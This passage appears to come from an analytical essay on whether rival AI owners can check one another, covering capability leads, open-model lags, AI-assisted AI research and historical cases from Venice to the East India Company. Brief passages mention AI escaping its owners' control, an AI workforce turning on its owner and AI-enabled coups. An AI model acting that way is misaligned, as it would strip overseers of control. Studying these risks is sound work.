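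The replacements mostly show how fast OpenAI was improving its own products. The count is of models, not owners, so a company seems to lose its lead when its new model overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1 took first place from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, and together they led for 194 days. By the index's scores and release dates, OpenAI appears to have held first place for nearly all of the 14 months from April 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

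Even so, OpenAI's margin was often tiny. The table gives each company's best score in Epoch AI's June 2026 data. The last column converts each company's gap from first place into months, based on Epoch AI's finding that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Company | Best model | Score | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | About a week |
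| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.4 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 149.7 | 10 months |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 months |

The scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differ by far less than the uncertainty in them, with confidence intervals of about 158 to 170 and 158 to 169. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so old scores can shift slightly. It relies partly on scores that developers report themselves.

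These positions correspond only loosely to compute. Google DeepMind used about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025 but was several months behind on this measure by June. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI chips, counting only those obtained through official channels, yet four of them (Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek) scored above SpaceXAI. Diffusion is probably a large part of the reason. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

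DeLong is more confident that the field is levelling out. He argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge on the index has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. But the index has no natural zero, so adding 100 points to every score would shrink the percentages without changing the models.

### How far behind the open models are

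The lag between the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind is a useful estimate of how quickly AI capabilities spread, because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months and the difference in score averaged 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

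The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of those recalculations. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. An 8-point gap is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the stricter figure seems closer to what most people mean by "behind".

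Other measures give roughly similar lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model scored 60 on that index and GLM-5.2 scored 51. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

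Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separately estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills. It gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. An attack on one of these networks required 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the best closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the networks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to 10 months.

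AISI considers the network result weaker because it comes from fewer tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A later test gives some reason to doubt that they will. AISI and its American counterpart evaluated Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. A developer that trains on a rival's answers may learn little about tasks that the rival's product rarely performs for the public.

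The trend is unclear. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed up to early 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly from three months. The two institutes measured different skills over different periods, and a difference of a month is well within the uncertainty. The evidence supports a lag of several months and shows no sign of one lasting several years.

### What developers keep to themselves

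All of these estimates depend on models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the gap between closed and open models, for two reasons. Leading closed developers don't always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public questions.

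A developer's staff can also use a model before it is finished and ready to sell. According to a chart OpenAI published, its median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, staff had the model about six weeks before the first customers.

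Holding a model back for six weeks gives a leading developer a small advantage if capability doubles every four months, since its internal model is then about 1.3 times as capable as its public one. If capability doubles monthly, the factor is about 2.8. Developers also have more reason to delay release if a model is worth more to them for doing research than as a product, and in the extreme case a few executives could keep the model for themselves.

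Unreleased models could make public comparisons between two closed developers wrong in either direction. OpenAI's rivals also have unreleased models, and the company in second place on the public index might be first in private. This makes it harder for owners to check each other's power, because they can't easily tell when they need to act if they don't know who is ahead.

### AI that does AI research

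The strongest reason to expect a leader to pull away is that its models could help build their successors. A developer with better models would then do research faster, which would give it still better models. This would raise r in the growth equations.

Feedback of this kind doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes four months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the times are 4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 20 months. If each takes 20% longer instead, progress keeps slowing even with AI's help.

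According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic reported that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, and that the amount of code per person had risen eightfold. Anthropic has good access to the facts but also an interest in showing that its product works. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes AI that can fully build its own successors as a future possibility and warns that it might increase the risk of people losing control.

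An eightfold increase in code probably means much less than an eightfold increase in research. If writing code took half of a research team's time and became eight times as fast, the team would be only about 1.8 times as productive, because the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for chips to finish them, would take as long as before. OpenAI's spending figures are even harder to interpret, because they measure what researchers used, not what they achieved.

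The most thorough attempt to model the problem is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists. Cunningham and Whitfill summarised it in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to cause runaway growth. They break the feedback into links and ask how strong each one is. The most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

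They also list ways an acceleration could fizzle out. Developers could run short of data, experiments, or chips for training or running models. AI could also get very good at research and development without getting much better at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their numerical estimates are a first draft, and METR describes them as very loose.

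Others have found less reason to expect a sudden change. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Just as the robot may pick only the low-hanging fruit, such agents may make only the easy improvements and leave the difficult ones to people. If so, fast early progress is weak evidence of how far they will get.

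METR has tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000. At the estimated human rate, that would buy a speed-up of about 4%, but The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. The test covers one small task at a late stage, where even experts mostly fail, and newer models may do better. It is still a closer measure of research progress than counts of code.

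The balance between owners also depends on who can use the AI researcher. If OpenAI sells access to its best model, Anthropic's engineers can use it too, unless the contract or the software prevents it, and both companies speed up. The feedback favours the leader most when the leader keeps its model private. Strong feedback would therefore do the most damage to rough parity while the model is private, which is also when public tests are least informative.

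### Where followers catch up and where they don't

A leading developer may not keep a meaningful advantage even if its compute grows faster than its rivals' for decades. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer that spends more on training every year with a follower whose spending stays constant. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both, so the follower also improves, but more slowly.

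Let C be the amount of compute they both start with, adjusted for the efficiency of their chips and algorithms. After t years the leader has bᵗC and the follower aᵗC, where b is greater than a and both are greater than 1. If P measures performance, the follower eventually catches up when

P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC) → 0 as t grows

Fogelson and colleagues call such measures "meek" and all others "mighty". They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek. For example, nobody can score more than 100% on a test, so as the leader gets close to 100%, the follower has time to get close as well. A measure without a limit is normally meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Raising compute from 10²⁶ to 10⁵² operations increases this double logarithm by only about 0.3 in base 10.

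The same skill can be meek on one measure and mighty on another. For example, Fogelson and colleagues project both the chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour and the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. They start the two developers level at GPT-4 in March 2023. They assume that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months and that the follower moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their formulas give these results:

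| Years after the start | Success on one-hour tasks: leader | Success on one-hour tasks: follower | Time horizon: leader | Time horizon: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 42% | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes |
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the follower falls behind for a few years and then nearly catches up. But the gap in time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, keeps growing until the leader's model can handle about seven years of full-time work, compared with less than two weeks for the follower's. Fogelson and colleagues present these as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

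The two measures diverge because small differences in reliability compound over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. But by one standard estimate of how training scales, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute.

Which measure to use depends on what someone wants from the model. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a supercomputer. But when two chess programs play each other, the stronger one still tends to win. Many contests for power also depend on being better than an opponent, so a leader could keep winning them even after its absolute advantage had become tiny. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rewards that depend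 on rank.

The result also assumes that the follower receives all general progress in chips and algorithms. If leaders keep their best algorithms secret, followers catch up more slowly, but they still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared. This could take a long time. The gap widens before it narrows on every meek measure, and an owner could do a great deal of damage in the meantime. However, the leader may not be able to increase its spending forever, and if it can't, its advantage might stop growing even on the mighty measures.

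Many followers' models may already be good enough for ordinary commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. That would limit what a leader could charge and slow the increasing returns that come from revenue. It would help chip owners, who are less directly threatened by cheap models. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sketches four futures for the AI market, based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital they take to build. The suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four.

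Some dangerous capabilities require only a certain level of skill, such as helping a novice run a phishing campaign or reproduce a known software flaw. Followers will probably reach that level, and restricting their chips would only delay them. Other capabilities have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit at once or how fast it adapts to a defender. The owner with the most compute could stay ahead of everyone in these capabilities.

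Rivals that catch up with a leading developer don't necessarily protect anyone else. Tracking a government's critics may well be a threshold task, because once a model can read their messages and match their faces accurately enough, a better one adds little. Once several developers can supply such a model, no single company can deny it to the government. The critics would be safer with a lone leader that refused to sell, but they would have no way to make it refuse.

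## Historical evidence on rival holders of wealth and force

The size of a developer's lead affects whether its rivals could restrain it, but whether they would try is a separate question. History provides some evidence on the second question, because landowners, merchants and soldiers have often been able to resist whoever held the most power. They sometimes resisted, but at other times they made a deal that excluded everyone else.

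### Landholders and slave soldiers

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, asked why kings in Western Europe came to rule longer than sultans in the Islamic world. They compared reign lengths in the two regions over several centuries, treating a long reign as a sign of political stability. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century. According to *Feudalism as a Contested Concept*, an essay on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, reign lengths began to diverge during the tenth century, partly because European kings became less likely to be overthrown.

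Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers got their armies. Early European kings collected too little tax to pay soldiers, so they required landholders to supply troops and rewarded mounted warriors with land. These men had their own income and armed followers, so a king who wanted them to fight had to bargain with them. Muslim sultans relied on mamluks, slaves imported from non-Muslim lands and trained as soldiers. Sultans with mamluk armies needed local notables less, which left the notables with less bargaining power. Blaydes and Chaney suggest this may be why the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced the king, happened in England and not in Egypt.

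One objection to their measure is that a long reign shows that a ruler was secure, not necessarily that he was restrained. Louis XIV of France had the longest verified reign of any monarch, but few people would call his government limited.

*Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025), a study of more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia between 1000 and 1799, instead attributes much of the difference to rules of succession. Where sons normally succeeded their fathers, rulers lasted just over 15 years on average, compared with about six years elsewhere. A young heir can expect to rule for a long time, and a clear line of succession gives others less reason to fight over the throne. Smith argues that such rules seldom survived near Inner Asia, where cavalry warfare rewarded dynasties that chose a proven commander as ruler. Rulers about 2,000 kilometres away reigned roughly 50% longer than those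 in Inner Asia itself. He also cites research finding that Chinese emperors had longer and safer reigns than European kings, although imperial China did not depend on armed barons. Smith's evidence doesn't refute Blaydes and Chaney, because many other things vary with distance from Inner Asia, but it weakens the case for linking long reigns to landholders' bargaining power.

Blaydes and Chaney's account also has a timing problem. It gives a large role to the heavy cavalry charge, which made armies expensive and knights valuable, but Broadstreet dates this style of fighting to the late eleventh or early twelfth century, after the divergence had probably begun. Many historians also now reject the concept of feudalism as too vague to explain anything. The evidence that the lengths of reigns diverged is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why they did.

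If the explanation is right, mamluks are a closer parallel to an AI workforce than barons are. A baron could refuse his king because he had land, tenants and perhaps a castle. An AI system has no income or family, and its owner can run more copies of it without anyone's permission. A ruler who could staff an army or a tax office with AI would need to bargain less with the people who do that work now. Carvalho worries about this loss of dependence.

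The parallel fails because mamluks were people with ambitions. In 1250 a group of them killed the sultan of Egypt, and mamluks then ruled the country until 1517, with frequent coups. They also found ways to acquire lasting property. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes 2018) shows that land moved away from temporary, revocable grants from the sultan during those centuries. Soldiers who start with nothing can therefore become a propertied class that bargains like any other.

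An AI workforce could in one respect depend on its owner even more than the mamluks depended on their sultan, because whoever holds the weights can retrain it, whereas a sultan had to win his soldiers' loyalty. It could also turn on its owner, as the mamluks did, but it would then be no more answerable to the public. The supply of soldiers is a more hopeful comparison, because sultans had to keep buying recruits from abroad, which gave foreign suppliers some hold over them, and AI companies similarly have to keep buying chips.

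Even a successful check by landholders did little for most people at first. In 1215, English barons forced King John to agree to Magna Carta, which promised free men that the king would not imprison them or take their property without lawful judgement. This promise did not cover the large part of the peasantry that was not free.

### Venice

Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, attribute two political changes in Venice to the growth of long-distance trade. In their account, trade first enriched enough merchant families to limit the power of the doge, the city's elected head. It later made a few families rich enough to close the government to newcomers.

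Between 810 and 1032, every doge of Venice was related to another doge, and most came from three dynasties. Meanwhile, trade was making new families rich. One sign is that the number of people who endorsed the doge's documents, a mark of social standing, rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. On average, 59% of the names on three surviving documents belonged to families that do not appear in any earlier Venetian record.

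In Venice, a revolt against a doge who had given his brothers the best church posts ended in 1032 with the election of a silk merchant. After that, doges could no longer appoint their successors and had to obey a court of two judges. In 1172 a mob killed another doge after a disastrous naval expedition, and the leading merchants set up a parliament called the Great Council. It added new limits to the doge's oath of office at each election, and by 1192 the doge could do almost nothing without the approval of a smaller council that answered to the Great Council. The merchants also took power from the people, since the popular assembly lost part of its role in choosing the doge.

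For a time, new families kept joining the merchants at the top. A contract called the *colleganza* allowed someone with no money to trade overseas. Usually, an investor put up all the capital, bore any loss and took 75% of the profit, and the travelling merchant took the other 25%.

Puga and Trefler compiled the names of 8,178 members elected to Venice's Great Council between 1261 and 1296. By the end of that period, 50 new families held 13% of the seats, and 47 of the original 162 families had lost all of theirs. The older families tried and failed four times to change the rules, then succeeded in 1297 with a vote that gave control of elections to a body they dominated. By 1323 a man could sit in the Great Council only if his father and grandfather had sat there.

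The older families also placated many potential opponents by giving them seats on the council. They admitted 107 families that had held no seats just before 1297, and the council grew from about 415 members to about 950. After an armed uprising in 1310, they created the Council of Ten, a secretive security body that soon had its own police. Then they restricted access to the best trade routes. Only nobles could bid to charter the state's galleys, and a law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their own assessed wealth, which excluded poor merchants who traded with an investor's money.

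The surviving *colleganza* contracts show the extent to which commoners disappeared from this trade, where a commoner is a merchant whose family had no seat in the Great Council from 1261 onwards.

| Period | Surviving contracts | Share involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42% |
| 1201–1220 | 63 | 38% |
| 1221–1240 | 79 | 53% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

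The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 34 contracts come from a single notary. In the seven years before 1324, commoners appeared in seven of his 44 contracts, so their share of his contracts fell from 16% to 3%. With numbers this small, the fall could have been due to chance. No contracts survive from 1262 to 1309. But the laws are well documented, and later records of the galley trade are consistent with the same account. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 families owned 38% of the shares in the galleys. One merchant wrote to his son telling him to fix the price of wool with the other galley operators.

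Historians disagree about the motives. Some attribute the uprisings to personal grudges or clan rivalry, and an older tradition sees the Venetian nobility as public-spirited. Frederic Lane emphasised that enlarging the council calmed the feuds among leading families. That is compatible with Puga and Trefler's account, since a deal can keep the peace among the families it includes and still exclude the rest.

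The closed nobility continued to restrain the doge after ordinary Venetians had lost access to politics and the richest trades. When Doge Falier tried to overthrow the Great Council in 1355, the Council of Ten quickly stopped him and had him beheaded. A licensing system for AI developers could similarly shut out newcomers while the existing companies still checked one another, if those companies had enough influence over who got a licence.

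### England after 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked how the English government became able to promise not to seize its subjects' wealth. Earlier kings had forced rich people to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to tax and borrow, and Parliament included many people who would lose from a default. *Constitutions and Commitment* interprets the new arrangements in light of the winners' desire for secure property and an end to confiscation.

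The main evidence comes from the market for government debt. North and Weingast report that the debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. A fall in rates can show that lenders have become less afraid of default. For example, a lender who would accept 4% from a risk-free borrower needs about 13% if there is an 8% chance each year of getting nothing back. Rates can also fall for other reasons, such as peace or a better-organised market.

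Later research has disputed the effect on borrowing costs. Gregory Clark's *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) examined returns on farmland and other private assets from 1540 onwards. If 1688 had made property safer, investors should have accepted lower returns, but Clark found no such break and concluded that English property had already been fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution, and moved mainly with wars and political turmoil. David Stasavage's *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007) linked lower rates to periods when the Whigs, who had closer ties to lenders, controlled Parliament.

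These findings are consistent with the limits on the Crown and the very large rise in how much it could borrow, but they count against the idea that a constitutional rule reassures people as soon as it exists. Stasavage's result also suggests that lenders trusted the government when their own party ran it, which would be less encouraging for anyone without a party to represent them.

The revolution succeeded partly because people with different interests had joined forces against the Crown over the previous decades. Puga and Trefler describe Saumitra Jha's study of about 500 members of the Long Parliament, which sat from 1640 to 1660. Jha found that shares in overseas trading companies gave many of them a common interest in limiting the king's control of foreign trade. AI companies that own shares in one another could likewise be more willing to act together against a government that threatened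 them all.

Secure property did not bring freedom to everyone it affected. In 1698 Parliament ended the African slave trade monopoly of a company with close ties to the Crown and opened the trade to independent English merchants, who expanded it enormously. This limit on royal privilege benefited English traders but did far greater harm to the people they enslaved.

### Dividing the armed forces

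Rulers who fear their own armies often set up a presidential guard, a militia or an armed police force outside the army's command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Like distributed ownership, it divides force among rivals, but these rivals are all supposed to obey the same ruler.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether rulers can prevent coups by counterbalancing the military with other security forces, using new data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. They may have expected to lose their positions under the new regime. She found less support for the idea that separate forces fail to coordinate a coup.

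However, in *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a Hamilton College interview about her 2020 book, De Bruin said that counterbalancing doesn't deter coup attempts and sometimes provokes them, because soldiers resent the new force. It also makes an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* mentions her comparison of two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

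A hypothetical example shows how both results can matter. Suppose a group of countries has ten coup attempts in a decade, of which five succeed and five fail. If counterbalancing raises the number of attempts to 12 but cuts the success rate from 50% to 30%, about four will succeed and eight will fail. Fewer governments fall, but there are more failed attempts in which armed men fight each other.

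Causation is hard to establish here because rulers are most likely to create a rival force when they already expect a coup, so an attempt that follows may have been coming anyway. The same problem makes the finding about coup success more convincing, since the rulers who create rival forces are probably already in the most danger.

Counterbalancing protects whoever is in power, including dictators, and De Bruin warns that it can encourage repression of civilians. It also depends on soldiers deciding for themselves whether to fight. If two security forces ran on copies of the same AI model, having two might provide no check on an AI-enabled coup.

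### The Russian oligarchs

In 1995 and 1996 the Russian government borrowed from a few banks and pledged its shares in large oil and metals companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks sold the shares in auctions that they often ran themselves. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank obtained 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. In *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005), Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated that by 2003, 22 private owners controlled around 40% of sales in the industries they studied, which made control very unequal but still divided among multiple owners.

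Russia's oligarchs could cooperate against a common threat. In 1996, when a Communist seemed likely to win the presidency, leading oligarchs put aside their feuds and paid for Boris Yeltsin's re-election campaign. A year later, they were attacking one another in newspapers and on television over the sale of a telephone company.

Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, dealt with the oligarchs separately. He met a group of business leaders that July, and the widely reported understanding was that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Two oligarchs who owned television stations lost them and left the country. In October 2003 the police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, who had been funding opposition parties. The government presented Yukos with enormous tax bills and auctioned its main oil-producing subsidiary, which the state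 company Rosneft soon acquired. Other business leaders objected, but their protests faded quickly.

Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) offer an explanation in *Dictators and Oligarchs*, which models what kind of ruler the rich would choose. Sonin had earlier studied why they might want weak courts. A weak dictator is one whom any single oligarch can overthrow. He can't seize much, but he also can't stop the oligarchs from robbing one another. Only all the oligarchs acting together can remove a strong dictator, so he can stop the robbery, but he can also expropriate them one at a time.

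The oligarchs would gain as a group if they stopped spending money on taking each other's property. They may still prefer a weak dictator, especially when the economy is volatile, because each fears that a strong dictator would take his property. In the model, rivalry never makes everyone's property secure, because the oligarchs either keep taking from each other or accept a ruler who may take from them.

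An invented example shows why wealthy owners don't unite against a ruler who seizes their assets. Ten owners each have assets worth $10 billion, and the ruler takes everything from one of them. If the other nine expect one more seizure, each has a one in nine chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $1.1 billion. Suppose that joining a revolt costs each owner $2 billion and that the revolt works only if all nine take part. Each is then better off keeping quiet. If they expected the ruler to take everything eventually, they would all pay the $2 billion, so it helps him if they believe each seizure is the final one. He can also give one of the nine a share of the seized assets to stay out of the revolt, which then fails.

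Guriev and Sonin developed their model with Russia in mind, so its fit with Russia is only weak support for it. Public opinion offers another explanation. Many Russians believed that the oligarchs had stolen their companies, and an owner whom voters regard as a thief has few allies when the government moves against him. AI companies are less vulnerable in this way if people think they earned their position. But a government that moved against one of them could probably count on support from some of the others, which would expect to gain its customers, engineers and chips.

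### A company with an army

The English East India Company is probably the closest historical case to a private company with decisive power of its own. It began in 1600 as a trading company with a royal monopoly. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, it became the real power in Bengal, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect the province's taxes. In *The Anarchy* (2019), the historian William Dalrymple puts its army in 1803 at about 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's.

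The East India Company had many rivals. By the early 1760s it had beaten its French and Dutch competitors in Bengal and southern India. Around 1780, the three strongest powers in southern and central India, Mysore, Hyderabad and the Marathas, formed an alliance against it. The Company broke up the alliance with separate deals. In 1790 it fought Mysore with Hyderabad and the Marathas on its side, and in 1799 it destroyed Mysore's power. In 1803 it went to war with the Marathas. Hyderabad and the Marathas had each helped remove a power that might later have helped protect them, a risk the coalition models describe.

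The British state eventually restrained the Company because the Company depended on it for its charter, naval protection and, in a crisis, money. In 1769 and 1770 a famine in Bengal killed at least a million people, and by some estimates many more, while the Company went on collecting taxes. Parliament acted when the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan in 1772. An act of 1773 imposed some supervision, and another in 1784, 27 years after Plassey, put the Company's political decisions under a government board.

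British merchants who wanted a share of the trade also fought the Company, and in 1813 they persuaded Parliament to end its monopoly on most trade with India. They wanted its profits and did not object to its rule over Indians. The Company was still governing in 1857, when many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. Britain crushed the rebellion and transferred the Company's powers to the Crown in 1858, about a century after Plassey, but Indians could not vote out either ruler.

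The East India Company may have been harder to restrain than an AI company would be, because letters between London and Calcutta took about six months each way. A modern government would learn what a company was doing sooner. But the East India Company needed money and ships from London, while an AI company with its own data centres and power supply might need less from its government, which could make it harder to restrain.

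### When rivalry worked

Rivals restrained a ruler when the ruler needed something that only they could provide. European kings needed landholders' troops, the doge needed merchants' wealth and ships, and the English Crown needed loans. The rivals also had institutions for making decisions together. The Great Council and Parliament met regularly, could bind their members and could punish a ruler who broke the rules. Russia's oligarchs, by contrast, had a business association that could complain to the president but had no power over him.

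Whether a threat fell on everyone at once also mattered. Russian oligarchs who had united against the Communists stood aside when the state took Yukos. India's rulers had united against the East India Company, but it could still make peace with one and fight another. An attack on one holder of wealth or force seems not to have been enough to unite the others, even when they could see that they might be next.

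Oligarchy came about differently in Venice, where the checks on the doge were working well. The established families felt threatened by newcomers and controlled the rules for entry. They also had enough to offer that many people they might have excluded preferred to join them. This suggests that a stable balance among AI companies would be weak evidence that the industry was open.

Outsiders did best when the powerful needed them or when a rule for owners also covered other people. Magna Carta's protections came to protect more people as more became free, but this took centuries and the original bargain did not guarantee it.

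This evidence comes from a small and unusual set of cases. Historians study Venice, England and the East India Company because something remarkable happened there, while many cases in which rivals quietly shared the gains have left fewer records. Smith and De Bruin partly avoid this problem by comparing many dynasties or countries, but they measure the survival of rulers, which is weak evidence of how well anyone else lived.

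The checks in these cases also developed slowly. Venetian merchants took about 60 years to limit the doge after their trade with the East revived, and English borrowing costs took decades to settle. Rivals had time to notice and respond because armies and fortunes also grew slowly. If an AI developer could gain a decisive advantage in months, a remedy as slow as Parliament's would come too late.

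Every owner in these cases depended on other people. A Venetian galley needed a crew of more than 150, a coup needed soldiers who would follow orders, and the East India Company lost India to the Crown after its own troops turned on it. These cases can't show how rivals would behave if they didn't need other people.

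## Laboratory experiments and expert surveys

An experiment can vary how much the powerful need other people while keeping almost everything else the same. In *Violence, access, and competition in the market for protection*, Rogers, Smith and Wilson did this with 120 undergraduates, starting from the theory of North and colleagues.

Each session had four armed "elites" and eight "peasants", though the students' screens called them castles and people. A tournament in a simple number game decided who got which role, so that the winners would feel they had earned their role. Every five seconds, an elite could invest 2 cents in a peasant, who then produced 10 cents. Neither side could earn anything without the other.

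An elite could capture a peasant and take some of the peasant's output by force, but force destroyed much of it. Taking the maximum of 4 cents left the peasant with 0.9 cents and destroyed the other 5.1. The elite could instead free the peasant, who then decided how much to hand over and could leave for another elite. Elites could also pay 24 cents to fire a cannonball at a rival and scatter its peasants, or pay for a shield that gave each peasant a 50% chance of staying.

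In five sessions, each elite had room for three peasants, so there were 12 places for eight peasants. In the other five, each elite had room for only one, so at least four peasants were idle at any moment.

| Average result | 12 places | 4 places |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output a free peasant kept, second half | 63% | 28% |
| Income per peasant every five seconds, second half | 5.5 cents | 1.4 cents |
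| Cannonballs fired per session | 27 | 2 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum possible | 72% | 91% |

The income row combines the figures for free, captured and idle peasants. Both versions had four rival elites with the same weapons, yet the average peasant earned about four times as much when the elites were short of peasants. The peasants' protection came mainly from being able to leave, as Friedman argued about sellers and employers. In one session a captured peasant asked a second elite to fire on its captor. The captor's shield blocked the shot, but the peasant then threatened to rebel and got a raise.

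When places were scarce, the threat to leave was nearly worthless. One peasant who was handing over 70% of his output demanded a 60–40 split, and the elite replaced him with someone who handed over 70%.

The elites in those sessions hardly ever attacked one another, partly because the design gave an elite with no spare place nothing to gain by freeing a rival's peasant. But everyone else did worst in the sessions where the elites were most peaceful, so peace among owners could be a poor guide to how they treat other people.

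AI companies currently resemble the elites with spare places, at least in how they compete for engineers and paying customers. If Carvalho is right that AI will end the need for other people's labour, the companies would come to resemble the elites with one place each. Their position would be even stronger, because every elite in the experiment needed at least one peasant to earn anything. The experiment also left out votes and courts, which might have protected the peasants when the option to leave could not.

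### Whether a few rivals collude

With 12 places, the elites could have agreed in their private chat channels to demand more from every peasant. Rogers and colleagues expected them to try, but the chat logs contain no sign that they did. In the second half of these sessions, the four elites' combined revenue averaged between 20 and 34 cents every five seconds, which is not significantly more than the 32 cents they could have taken by force.

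Market experiments suggest that four rivals may be too many to collude. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler 2001; final version 2004) studied markets of two, three, four and five firms. Each firm chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by all producing less than they individually would like. The paper found some collusion with two firms, while markets with three tended to settle at the Nash equilibrium, without collusion. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive and often produced more than the equilibrium amount.

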